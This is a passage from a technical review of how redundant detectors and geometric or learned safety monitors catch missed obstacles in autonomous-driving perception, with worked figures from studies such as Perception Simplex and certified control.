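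These difficulties are invented for illustration, and Eckhardt and Lee also had to assume theirs. In their main example, the average program failed on two inputs in 10,000, and even the hardest inputs caused only 10% of programs to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under their model it would take seventeen.

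The formula gives an average over random choices of members, so a particular pair may share fewer errors. Members can also come from different procedures, such as training one detector on camera images and another on LiDAR scans. Littlewood and Miller extended the model, as Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, note in their own attempt to measure difficulty. If an object has difficulty a under one procedure and b under the other, then:

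P(both miss) = E[a] × E[b] + Cov(a, b)

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. Suppose 5% of objects are hard for the camera and a different 5% are hard for the LiDAR, with the same miss rates of 81% on hard objects and 1% on the rest. Then only 0.09% of objects are missed by both detectors, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. A designer should therefore look for ensemble members that find different objects hard.

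### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The classic test of independence used ordinary programs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students to write a program that reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Nine programs came from the University of Virginia and eighteen from the University of California at Irvine, and the students were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million new random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

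Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed.

Shared teaching does not explain the excess joint failures. One Virginia program failed 2,297 times and one Irvine program failed 936 times. Chance alone would produce about two joint failures, but the two programs failed together 325 times.

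Some of the faults came from the same oversight. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. Because of this fault, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input on which the second failed. Roughly half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

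They cautioned that the result applies to one small application and that most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. They concluded that the reliability of N-version programming can fall well short of what independence predicts, not that the method is useless. Neural detectors may have even more in common than these programs did, since developers often train them on the same images and build them from the same components.

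### Five cameras against five architectures

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, applied the N-version approach to detectors. They wanted measures of an ensemble's potential that do not depend on a voting rule. For each image, O is the set of everything on which any member was right or wrong, including real objects and ghost detections. Eᵢ is the set of member i's errors, both missed objects and ghosts. The two measures, coverage (Cov_OD) and certainty (Cer_OD), are then:

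Cov_OD = 1 − mean of |E₁ ∩ E₂ ∩ … ∩ Eₙ| / |O|

Cer_OD = 1 − mean of |E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₙ| / |O|

The mean is over all images. Coverage falls only when every member makes the same error, while certainty falls when any member makes an error. In the earlier scene, O has six elements, pedestrians A to E and ghost G. E is the only element that all three detectors get wrong, so coverage is 5/6. A is the only element that all three get right, so certainty is 1/6.

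Nagao and Machida recorded their images in Town03, a town in the CARLA driving simulator, which supplies exact reference boxes. They placed five cameras on the simulated car, one in the centre and the others 30 or 60 centimetres to either side, and recorded 2,000 images with each. In one experiment, they ran the same small detector, YOLOv8n, on images from a growing number of cameras. In the other, they used only the central camera and added four detectors with different architectures: RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD.

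| Members | Cov_OD, cameras | Cer_OD, cameras | Cov_OD, architectures | Cer_OD, architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.767 | 0.904 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.704 | 0.950 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 0.903 | 0.687 | 0.956 | 0.628 |

Two architectures on one camera covered as much as one architecture on five cameras, but the comparison probably understates the benefit of extra cameras. Nagao and Machida scored all five against the objects visible in the central view, and YOLOv8n's mAP fell from 0.522 in the centre to 0.206 on the far left. An object appears in a slightly different place in each view, so some boxes counted as errors may have been correct in their own image. The cameras were also close together, so the other views could show little that was missing from the central one.

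Each new architecture helped less than the one before, as the difficulty model predicts. The rate of errors common to all members fell from 19.4% with one detector to 9.6% with two, then to 6.8%, 5.0% and 4.4% with three, four and five. If five detectors each failed independently 19.4% of the time, all five would fail together about 0.03% of the time. After the first two members, the remaining errors are mostly on hard objects, where another detector is likely to fail too.

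### Which architectures complement each other

Nagao and Machida next added two detectors from the YOLO family and tested all 21 pairs and 35 triples of the seven. Their figures can be used to test whether the errors of each pair are independent. The rate of errors shared by both detectors plus the rate of errors made by at least one equals the sum of the detectors' separate error rates, so that sum is 2 − Cov_OD − Cer_OD. If the errors were independent, the shared error rate would be the product of the separate rates. For a given sum, that product is largest when the rates are equal, which gives the maximum shared error rate under independence.

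| Pair | Cov_OD | Shared errors | Most that independence allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 0.929 | 7.1% | 3.9% |
| RetinaNet and FCOS | 0.913 | 8.7% | 2.8% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.855 | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n | 0.845 | 15.6% | 4.1% |
| SSD and YOLOv5n | 0.842 | 15.8% | 5.2% |

YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n shared about 77% of an average member's errors, compared with 36% for FCOS and SSD. All three YOLO detectors together reached a coverage of 0.869, below the 0.929 of FCOS and SSD. Three related detectors can therefore take more computing time than two different ones and still form a worse ensemble.

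Nagao and Machida conclude that varied architectures give better coverage. This is broadly true, but SSD is an exception. It did well with FCOS but poorly with the YOLO detectors, and its pair with YOLOv5n had the lowest coverage of all 21 pairs. Detectors with different designs can therefore still make the same errors, so a developer has to measure the overlap for each combination.

The recommended third member is the detector with the lowest certainty when paired with each of the existing two. Starting from FCOS and SSD, this rule selects RT-DETR, which gives the best triple, at 0.947. YOLOv11n would have been only slightly worse, at 0.941. Low certainty can also mean that the new member makes many errors.

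Ghosts can raise coverage, which is a weakness in a measure for monitors. Suppose an image contains ten people and two detectors miss the same two, so coverage is 0.8. If one detector then adds ten ghosts that the other doesn't report, O grows to 20 and coverage rises to 0.9, although both detectors still miss the same two people. Nagao and Machida do not report misses and ghosts separately. Since detectors seldom report the same ghost, their overlap on missed objects alone is probably greater than the table suggests.

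### Do the two measures bound every voting rule?

Nagao and Machida state that the reliability of an ensemble lies between certainty and coverage for any voting strategy. They argue that no vote can correct an error that all members share or discard a detection that all members got right. The argument holds for the affirmative, consensus and unanimous rules if each object forms its own group and the vote only keeps or drops it, but it does not hold for every method of combining boxes.

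Weighted boxes fusion can exceed the upper limit because it creates boxes that no member produced. Suppose two detectors each place a pedestrian's box too far right by 30% of the box's width. One box is also too high by 8% of its height, and the other is too low by the same amount. Each has an IoU of 0.47 with the true box, so both detectors miss the pedestrian at the usual threshold of 0.5. But the two boxes have an IoU of 0.72 with each other, so the algorithm fuses them. If their scores are equal, the vertical errors cancel, and the fused box has an IoU of 0.54 with the true box, which counts as a correct detection.

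The lower limit can fail in a crowd. If two pedestrians stand so close that their boxes overlap strongly, the combining step may treat all the boxes as one group and keep only one pedestrian, even if every member detected both.

The experiments did not test the limits, because Nagao and Machida scored the combined outputs by mAP, which is on a different scale. The highest mAP of any pair or triple was 0.593, below the lowest certainty of any of them, 0.641. Coverage did correlate with mAP under the affirmative rule across the 35 triples (r = 0.72), so it is useful for comparing candidate ensembles. Nagao and Machida acknowledge that they left out weighted boxes fusion and used only a custom simulated dataset. Rankings from one simulated town may not hold on real streets, where cameras, weather and pedestrians differ.

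### Training data, pretraining and task

Safety-critical computers often run the same calculation two or three times and compare the results bit by bit. This catches random hardware faults, but identical copies of a detector fail on the same objects. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* points out that an exact comparison is also too strict for camera-based detection, where slightly different outputs can both be correct. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, see a conflict between functional safety standards and deep learning, whose results depend on chance and on the training data. They propose combining redundancy with diversity to reconcile the two. How much this helps depends on whether developers can make networks that fail on different inputs.

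Evidence from image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture, is discouraging. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained versions of the ResNet-18 network on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and usually changed only one thing at a time. They varied the architecture, the optimiser, the starting weights and the order of the data, and also trained networks on separate parts of the data. To compare networks, they measured error consistency:

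κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. κ measures how much they agree beyond chance, and is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. It was around 0.7 whatever differed between the two networks. At their average accuracy of 69%, this means that each network shared about four fifths of its errors with the other. Changing the architecture had no more effect on κ than random variation in the graphics hardware.

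All 13 networks misclassified the same 14.3% of the 50,000 test images, or about 7,150. If their errors had been independent and the images equally hard, the networks probably would not have all misclassified even one image.

Meding and colleagues then compared eleven very different models, including SimCLR, which learns its features without labels, and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. Even so, at least ten of the eleven failed on 11.5% of the images, and at least ten succeeded on 46%. Wrong labels explained only a small part of this pattern. Without these two groups of images, the consistency between many pairs of models fell close to zero. Varied pretraining can therefore produce different errors on images of medium difficulty, but it does little for the hardest ones. In 81% of cases, people with no experience of machine learning could tell which of two images was harder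 for the networks, so the difficulty is partly visible in the image. Choosing among ImageNet's many classes is a different task from finding a pedestrian, so the proportions may differ for detectors.

Combining detectors seems to help more when their architectures differ. In *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023) combined detectors of similar accuracy on COCO. An ensemble of three sizes of EfficientDet reached an mAP of 0.515. Replacing the smallest with DetectoRS, a different design, raised this to 0.536. The largest EfficientDet and DetectoRS reached 0.534 as a pair, slightly more than all six detectors in the study combined (0.532).

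Wu and colleagues also added a network trained for a different task, semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel. They turned each connected region of one class into a box and gave it the region's average score. In one photograph, two of three detectors missed a bus, and so did their combined output, but the ensemble found it when the segmentation network was added. On average, the extra network made little difference, raising mAP from 0.8415 to 0.8425 for the ensemble of three detectors on Pascal VOC.

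### Different sensors

Adding a second type of sensor is the most promising way to get different errors, because darkness that hides a pedestrian from a camera does not stop LiDAR's laser pulses. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes and recorded which of the 187,544 real objects each detector found. The table compares the share of objects that both missed with the share expected if the misses were independent.

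| Distance | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The covariance between the two detectors' misses is positive within every distance band. Distant objects cover few pixels and return few laser points, but distance therefore can't be the whole explanation for the shared misses. The relative excess is largest under 10 metres, where the detectors miss almost twice as many of the same objects as they would if their misses were independent.

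Even so, a LiDAR detector would be a useful monitor for a camera detector at close range. Within 10 metres, it found 72% of the objects that the camera detector missed, compared with 42% over all distances. The camera detector found 67% of the LiDAR detector's misses within 10 metres, but only 22% over all distances. The camera detector was most useful for small objects. It alone found 13.7% of pedestrians and 16.8% of traffic cones, but only 2.9% of trucks.

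The high miss rates partly reflect a strict matching rule. Cao and colleagues required an IoU above 0.3 on the ground plane, so a detector had to place a pedestrian with a footprint 70 centimetres wide to within about 38 centimetres sideways. Cameras estimate distance poorly, so some of the camera's misses may be pedestrians that were detected but placed wrongly. A monitor with a looser rule might catch more. The share of objects that both detectors missed was also higher with weaker camera detectors, though the camera still did relatively better on pedestrians than on cars. Cao and colleagues did not analyse weather or lighting, the conditions in which the two sensors should differ most.

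Separate sensors can also fail from a shared cause outside the detectors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats it as reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under isolated conditions, such as when sunlight blinds a camera but leaves a radar working. The assumption can be wrong when software freezes or delays sensor data before the system combines it, or when bad weather coincides with a worn or misaligned sensor.

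## Surrogates that check a simpler question by other means

A safe surrogate can avoid some of the errors that detectors share by doing a simpler task in a different way. To prevent a collision, a car has to detect that something solid is in its path and how far away it is, but it doesn't have to identify the object as a pedestrian, a deer or a fallen ladder. A checkable surrogate can detect and locate the object geometrically from LiDAR distances.

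In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road with a bicycle. The car's software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and ended up ignoring the pedestrian's presence. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, list this among four investigated fatal crashes in which the automation failed to register what was in front of the car. They argue that a system that only has to avoid collisions does not need class labels. If the obstacles occupy areas O₁ to Oₘ, the car has to stay out of their union, O₁ ∪ … ∪ Oₘ, whatever kind of object is in each area. Classes still help a planner predict how objects will move.

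The simpler task also tolerates some errors. The car brakes early if the surrogate places an obstacle too close, but may hit the obstacle if the surrogate places it too far away. Bansal and colleagues therefore limit only overestimates of distance, to 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance. The surrogate may also ignore anything completely hidden behind an obstacle it has already found, because the car would reach the nearer one first.

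### How the LiDAR algorithm finds obstacles

Perception Simplex uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that separates obstacles from the road. A rotating LiDAR has a vertical stack of lasers, so in each direction it records a column of points. For each pair of neighbouring points in the column, the algorithm calculates the angle of the line between them:

α = arctan(Δz / Δx)

Here Δz is the difference in height and Δx is the horizontal distance. On a flat road the angle is close to zero. The algorithm starts at the lowest point, which it treats as road, and works upwards. If the angle changes by more than the 10-degree threshold, the algorithm marks that point and every point above it in the column as an obstacle.

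Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, proved when this works. For an upright obstacle on flat ground and a LiDAR without measurement noise, the algorithm detects the obstacle if and only if one of these conditions holds:

- at least two beams hit it;
- one beam hits it, and the line from the last road point to that hit is steeper than the threshold.

Two hits are enough because they lie one above the other, so the line between them has an angle of 90 degrees. If the line from the road to the lower hit has angle α, the algorithm measures changes of α and then 90° − α. These add to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more.

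Suppose a LiDAR sits 2 metres above the road, its beams are 0.3 degrees apart, and an obstacle stands 40 metres away. A beam pointing 3.0 degrees downwards reaches the road at 38.2 metres. The next two beams pass the 40-metre mark at heights of 11 and 32 centimetres. Anything taller than 32 centimetres gets two hits, and the algorithm is certain to detect it. A box 25 centimetres tall gets one hit, and the line from the road to that hit rises at only 3.5 degrees, so the algorithm treats the box as part of the road.

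The beams spread out with distance, so the smallest detectable height grows. For the 64-beam LiDAR on Waymo's cars, Bansal and colleagues calculated that it stays below half a metre up to the sensor's full range of 75 metres. This also held for surfaces leaning at 60 degrees and for objects with a gap beneath them, such as the body of a car. They also derived versions of the theorem for sloping roads and noisy measurements. Each version relaxes one assumption and keeps the others, so none covers a leaning object on a hill measured by a noisy sensor.

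Three conditions apply throughout:

- Every beam that meets something solid within range must produce a recorded return. Fog, rain, dust and smoke can prevent this, and so can very dark, mirror-like or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams not to pass on either side of it, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres.
- At least one beam must reach the road in front of the obstacle. Waymo's roof LiDAR first reaches the road at 6.7 metres, so closer obstacles need additional sensors mounted lower on the car.

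The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from the road. Depth Clustering also groups points into objects and filters out noise, which reduces false alarms. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed these steps. The noise filter could in principle delete points from an obstacle that the separation step is guaranteed to find.

The researchers tested the complete algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. These contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, counted frame by frame, and the algorithm detected 7,402 of them (97.8%) by the automatic criteria. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the object or misplaced, and ten to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two boxes, which left no genuine misses. This result is encouraging, but it depends on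 the researchers' judgment of the doubtful cases. Successive frames also often show the same vehicle, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than 7,565.

### From a missed obstacle to the brakes

Perception Simplex takes its name from the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-analysed controller takes over when a more capable one approaches an unsafe state. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. In Perception Simplex, the primary detector belongs to Apollo 5.0, Baidu's self-driving software. Whenever the primary detector or the surrogate produces a new list, the comparator goes through the surrogate's obstacles:

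1. If the primary detector's list covers the obstacle, the comparator moves on to the next one.
2. If not, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could meet before the car can stop, given their speeds and the obstacle's greatest possible acceleration.
3. If they could meet, it applies the brakes.

An object that only the primary detector reports does not trigger braking. The override also ends as soon as the primary detector finds the missing obstacle, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be better than colliding with another vehicle, but the surrogate cannot judge this. It therefore protects against missed objects but not against bad decisions about objects the primary detector has found.

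The car can stop in time only if it is slow enough. Let D be the distance at which detection is guaranteed, less a safety margin, a the braking deceleration and L the delay before braking. The highest safe speed is then:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues used a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 10 milliseconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres tall, about the height of a sedan's rear. These values gave a speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a D of only 21 metres. The simulated LiDAR had a range of 100 metres, but its 32 beams were too far apart to guarantee two hits on the obstacle much beyond that D.

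The delay of 10 milliseconds is optimistic. In the worst measured case, detection took 38 milliseconds and the comparison and decision took another 10. A delay of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s. But a real car also has to wait for the next scan and for its brakes to respond, and a total delay of 0.3 seconds would lower the limit to 15.7 m/s (56 km/h).

Perception Simplex was tested in 2,400 simulations in which the car approached a stationary vehicle at speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and from distances of 10 to 100 metres. In a third of the runs, the vehicle was deleted from the primary detector's output. Below the speed limit, Perception Simplex had the same outcomes as a car that braked immediately. Some collisions were unavoidable, since a car travelling at 15 m/s needs 15 metres to stop and the vehicle was sometimes only 10 metres ahead. Above the limit, Perception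 Simplex had more collisions than a car that braked immediately.

The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away from the car, but not an oncoming car or a pedestrian who steps into the road.

### The obstacle in the next lane

A common objection to simple detectors is that they would make the car brake constantly. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured how far this is true of Perception Simplex. They placed a stationary obstacle either in the car's own lane or just inside the next lane, and in both cases made the driving software behave as though it had not detected the obstacle. They ran each set-up ten times in the CARLA simulator, ending a run if the monitor brought the car to a complete stop.

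| Monitor | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex with lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Perception Simplex prevented every collision, but in nine of ten runs it stopped for an obstacle the car would have passed safely. The version in the last row uses the driving software's lane detection. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. The researchers deliberately put the obstacle close to the lane boundary, so these figures are a poor guide to how often the monitor would interfere on an ordinary drive.

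Safety engineers normally keep neural outputs out of a safety monitor. Bansal and colleagues proved that using lane information does not weaken the guarantee if lane detection works and is independent of obstacle detection. In their model, the two are independent if neither uses the other's output, which is a weaker condition than statistical independence. In their experiment, TransFuser++, a single end-to-end driving network, produced both the lanes and the objects from the same sensor data, so a confusing scene could cause errors in both.

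If both fail, the lane information can mislead the monitor. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ the probability that an unmonitored missed object does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error makes the surrogate fail too. With both errors present, the probabilities of system failure are:

- f₁ for Perception Simplex;
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with lane information added;
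- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a monitor.

Bansal and colleagues describe the extra risk from lane information as marginal, but whether it is marginal depends on the values of f₁, f₂ and f₃. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the three probabilities are 0.20, 0.56 and 0.92.

Another remedy is to let the planner make a new plan before the car brakes. The surrogate sends the planner the position of the missed obstacle, and the car follows the new plan if it passes the safety check. In a separate simulator, nuPlan, the car completed 29 of 39 routes with an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner began a lane change before the car entered the braking zone.

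### Intel's hierarchical monitor

Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, tried to reduce false alarms within the surrogate itself. Their monitor, developed at Intel Labs, also starts with geometry. It scans each LiDAR column from the bottom up, following the road as long as the slope between neighbouring points stays below about 5 degrees. It then gives each point an obstacle score. Points on the road surface or high enough for the car to drive under score 0, points clearly between these heights score 1, and points just above the road get a score that depends on the local slope.

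Two neural networks help with the ambiguous points. One uses LiDAR data to estimate which areas around the car are occupied, and the other assigns a class to each pixel in the camera image. The monitor combines the results as follows:

- It keeps every point with an obstacle score above 0.9, whatever the networks predict.
- It discards every point with a score of 0.5 or less.
- It keeps a point in between if either network is confident that it belongs to an object, or if both give it moderate support.

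The remaining points form an occupancy grid, a map of the cells around the car that contain something solid. The monitor compares this grid with the primary detector's boxes and adds any objects the detector missed.

Buerkle and colleagues tested it on the Lyft driving dataset, with PointPillars as the primary detector. They counted 3,046 objects on the road up to 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side.

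| System | Missed objects | False detections |
|---|---|---|
| Height filter, sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| Height filter, default setting | 15 | 41 |
| Default height filter and both networks | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars alone, score threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
| PointPillars with the complete monitor | 4 | 62 |

With the networks, the miss count was as low as at the sensitive setting, with about a ninth of the false detections. The four remaining misses were all vehicles largely hidden behind a nearer one that the monitor had detected. PointPillars, by contrast, missed a clearly visible cyclist even at a lower threshold of 0.3.

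These results answer part of the objection about alarms. Only 1.9% of the objects the monitor reported were false detections, but Buerkle and colleagues do not report how many frames contained one, so the figures do not show how often a car would brake unnecessarily. The false detections came from plants at the road's edge, low branches and spray behind other cars. A map of the road had already excluded most of the surroundings, and errors in the map caused some of the remaining alarms.

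The matching rule was also lenient. One occupied cell touching an object's reference box counted as a detection, whereas Bansal and colleagues required the surrogate to cover 75% of the obstacle's width.

Buerkle and colleagues argue for safety on the grounds that the networks cannot remove a point that the height filter has clearly marked as an obstacle. This limits the harm a neural error can do, but they prove nothing about detection, and eleven of the 3,046 objects were found only because the networks supported them. The LiDAR network's design is based on PointPillars, the primary detector in the test, so the two may well fail on the same unusual objects.

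### Certified control

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) doubt that a monitor with its own perception can ever be verifiable, tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (preventing collisions across a wide range of ordinary conditions) all at once. These aims conflict in falling snow. If the monitor treats snowflakes as obstacles, it stops the car unnecessarily. If it uses a crude filter to ignore scattered points, it may also ignore a motorcycle. A filter that can tell snow from a motorcycle may be too complex to verify.

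In their solution, the main system sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, such as driving on at the current speed, and a selection of sensor readings that show that the action is safe. The LiDAR signs its readings cryptographically, so the main system can select among them but cannot alter or invent any. The main system can use any algorithm to remove the snow. The monitor only has to check the result, which is much easier than producing it.

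For driving ahead, the certificate contains rows of LiDAR points that together span the cross-section of the lane. The monitor checks that:

- no point is closer than the car's stopping distance;
- each row reaches both edges of the lane, and the rows extend from the bottom of the required area to the top;
- the gaps between neighbouring points and between rows are no larger than a set limit.

Each laser return shows that the beam's path was clear up to the point where it reflected. If these points are close enough together, a large obstacle within the stopping distance would have blocked at least one of the beams. The proof uses the lemma that if points on a line are never more than δ apart, and the first and last points are within δ of the line's ends, then any segment longer than δ contains at least one point. Jackson and colleagues proved the lemma by hand and checked it with Z3, an automated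 theorem prover, for up to about 100 points. They also proved by hand that the monitor's code carries out its checks correctly.

The step from one dimension to two contains a small error. Suppose the rows are 10 centimetres apart and each point may lie up to 2 centimetres above or below its row. Jackson and colleagues add these figures and conclude that nothing taller than 12 centimetres and wider than the horizontal gap can fit between the points. But if the points in the upper row are all 2 centimetres too high and those in the lower row 2 centimetres too low, the gap is 14 centimetres, and an obstacle 13 centimetres tall can fit. The limit should include the deviation twice. This is easy to correct, but the error shows that a verified program can still rest on a faulty argument about the physical world.

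The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the software that produces the certificate has 2,162. All but 98 of those 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the difference is smaller if only code written for the task counts. A production system with neural networks would be far larger, but the monitor could stay the same.

Jackson and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates from which the main system had removed the confetti. They then altered the main system so that it also removed thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches. Removing the cables left gaps in the rows, and the monitor rejected the certificate. These tests show that the scheme can work, but they provide no miss or alarm rates, and the LiDAR did not yet sign its readings.

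The certificate cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss objects that are tall but very thin. The main system can also cause false alarms. If a software fault prevents it from assembling a valid certificate, the car stops even on an empty road.

This certificate takes the lane's position as given. Jackson and colleagues also designed a certificate for lane markings, but they have not verified its checker. The certificate caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but failed when other cars hid the markings or the paint had faded.

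*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars* (Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues) extended the idea to a scene divided into separate objects. The monitor checks that the points assigned to an object are close together and move at compatible speeds, and that points labelled as road are at ground level. It also checks for gaps in the scene and for objects within the stopping distance, allowing for their movement. In a simulated version of the Tempe crash, it detected that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have ordered emergency braking. The velocity checks need a three-dimensional velocity for every LiDAR point, which ordinary LiDARs do not measure. The checks also ignore sensor noise, and can fail when a surface lies at a shallow angle to the beams, because neighbouring points on it are then far apart.

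### Depth and motion cues in FuzzOD

*Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes FuzzOD, a monitor that looks for unrecognised objects with a camera alone. It is part of an automated valet parking (AVP) system, in which a car parks itself at walking or jogging pace. A neural network called rigidmask estimates depth and motion from the images, and the monitor measures how well these estimates agree with the primary detector's objects. Fuzzy logic then turns the agreement into a risk level. Its rules combine graded terms such as "low overlap" or "large difference in depth", each of which can be partly true, rather than applying a single cut-off.

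Esen and Liao placed animals in a simulated car park. The detector usually failed to recognise them because its training data contained none, but the risk level rose and another safety component stopped the car. They report no miss or alarm rates.

*FuzzRisk* (2024), a related monitor by Liao and others, extracts nearby objects from a depth map and compares them with the primary detector's boxes. The differences correlated strongly with the detector's real errors on the nuScenes dataset. In a simulation, the monitor slowed the car for a cow, an object absent from the detector's training data. Without the monitor, the car hit the cow.

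These examples suggest that depth estimation can succeed where classification fails, since a cow has a shape and a distance even if a network has no category for it. But the evidence is weaker than for the LiDAR surrogates. Nobody has shown how tall or how close an object must be for the depth network to detect it. The depth network also learned from images and uses a camera, so darkness or glare may cause it and the primary detector to fail together.

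### What the geometric checks take for granted

The LiDAR monitors differ in how they treat a missing return. Perception Simplex cannot detect a black or mirror-like object that reflects no measurable light back to the sensor, because the object produces no points. Intel's monitor has the same problem, and its camera network cannot help because it only evaluates points that the LiDAR has recorded. In certified control, a missing return leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the certificate if the gap is too large. This is safer but harder to use on an open road, where many beams reach nothing within range. Guajardo and colleagues fill such gaps with points at infinite distance, so the sensor must be able to distinguish open sky from an object that absorbs its light. Glass is a problem even for certified control, because a beam can pass through it and return from something behind it.

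Intel's monitor assumes that every relevant object returns LiDAR points unless it is hidden. Buerkle and colleagues checked this on the Lyft data and found more than two LiDAR points on over 99.8% of relevant objects. The few objects without any points were completely hidden. This supports the assumption for ordinary road users in that dataset, but not for a tyre or a plank on the road.

All three approaches also depend on knowing where the sensor is and which way it points. If a knock turns the LiDAR sideways by half a degree, its measurements of the lane shift by 35 centimetres at 40 metres. Certified control would then check a strip of road slightly to one side of the car's path and could miss an obstacle at the edge of the lane. A signature on the readings would not reveal the error, because the sensor would be signing correct distances measured in the wrong direction.

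## Surrogates that learn when the detector fails

The geometric monitors compare the primary detector's list of objects with measured distances, so they need a LiDAR or a good depth estimate. A learned surrogate can work from the detector's own input or internal features. Developers build one by running the detector on scenes with known contents and training another model on the results. To help much in catching missed objects, that model has to predict the detector's errors, not just imitate its output.

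### Imitating the detector and predicting its errors

In research on explainable AI, a surrogate is usually an imitator. *Concept Tree* (2019) describes the procedure for a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. The developer feeds inputs to the original model, records its answers and fits the tree to them. The tree's quality as an imitator is its fidelity. If D(x) is the detector's output for scene x and S(x) is the surrogate's, then:

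fidelity = share of scenes for which S(x) = D(x)

This formula does not include the correct answer. An imitator with a fidelity of 1 misses every pedestrian that the detector misses, so a comparator never finds a disagreement and the safety gain is zero.

An imperfect imitator sometimes disagrees with the detector, but not necessarily where the detector is wrong. If the detector misses a person in 100 of 1,000 images, an imitator with 98% fidelity disagrees with it on 20 of the 1,000. If these 20 are spread evenly, they include 2 of the 100 misses and 18 false alarms, and raising the fidelity to 99% halves the number of misses caught. In practice the disagreements may cluster on hard images, which would help, but the imitator would then be useful only because of its errors in imitating the detector, much like a weak ensemble member.

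*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. When the models had to click on items in an image, a second run of GPT-6.1, which is close to a perfect imitator of the first, exposed only 4 of the first run's 23 errors, while a different model exposed 14. Both figures come from a small sample.

An error predictor learns from a different label:

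z(x) = 1 if the detector missed a relevant object in scene x, and 0 otherwise

Developers need reference boxes to calculate z for the training scenes, but the finished monitor runs without them and does not have to find the pedestrian itself. Dario and colleagues use the term "model scope" for the set of inputs that a particular model handles correctly. An error predictor is trained to learn the limits of this scope, whereas a monitor for unfamiliar images learns the limits of the training data.

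Some monitors designed to catch model errors still check only the objects that the detector reports. Dario and colleagues, for example, stored the detector's internal features for correct runway detections and rejected new detections whose features fell outside the stored ranges.

### What a readable surrogate offers

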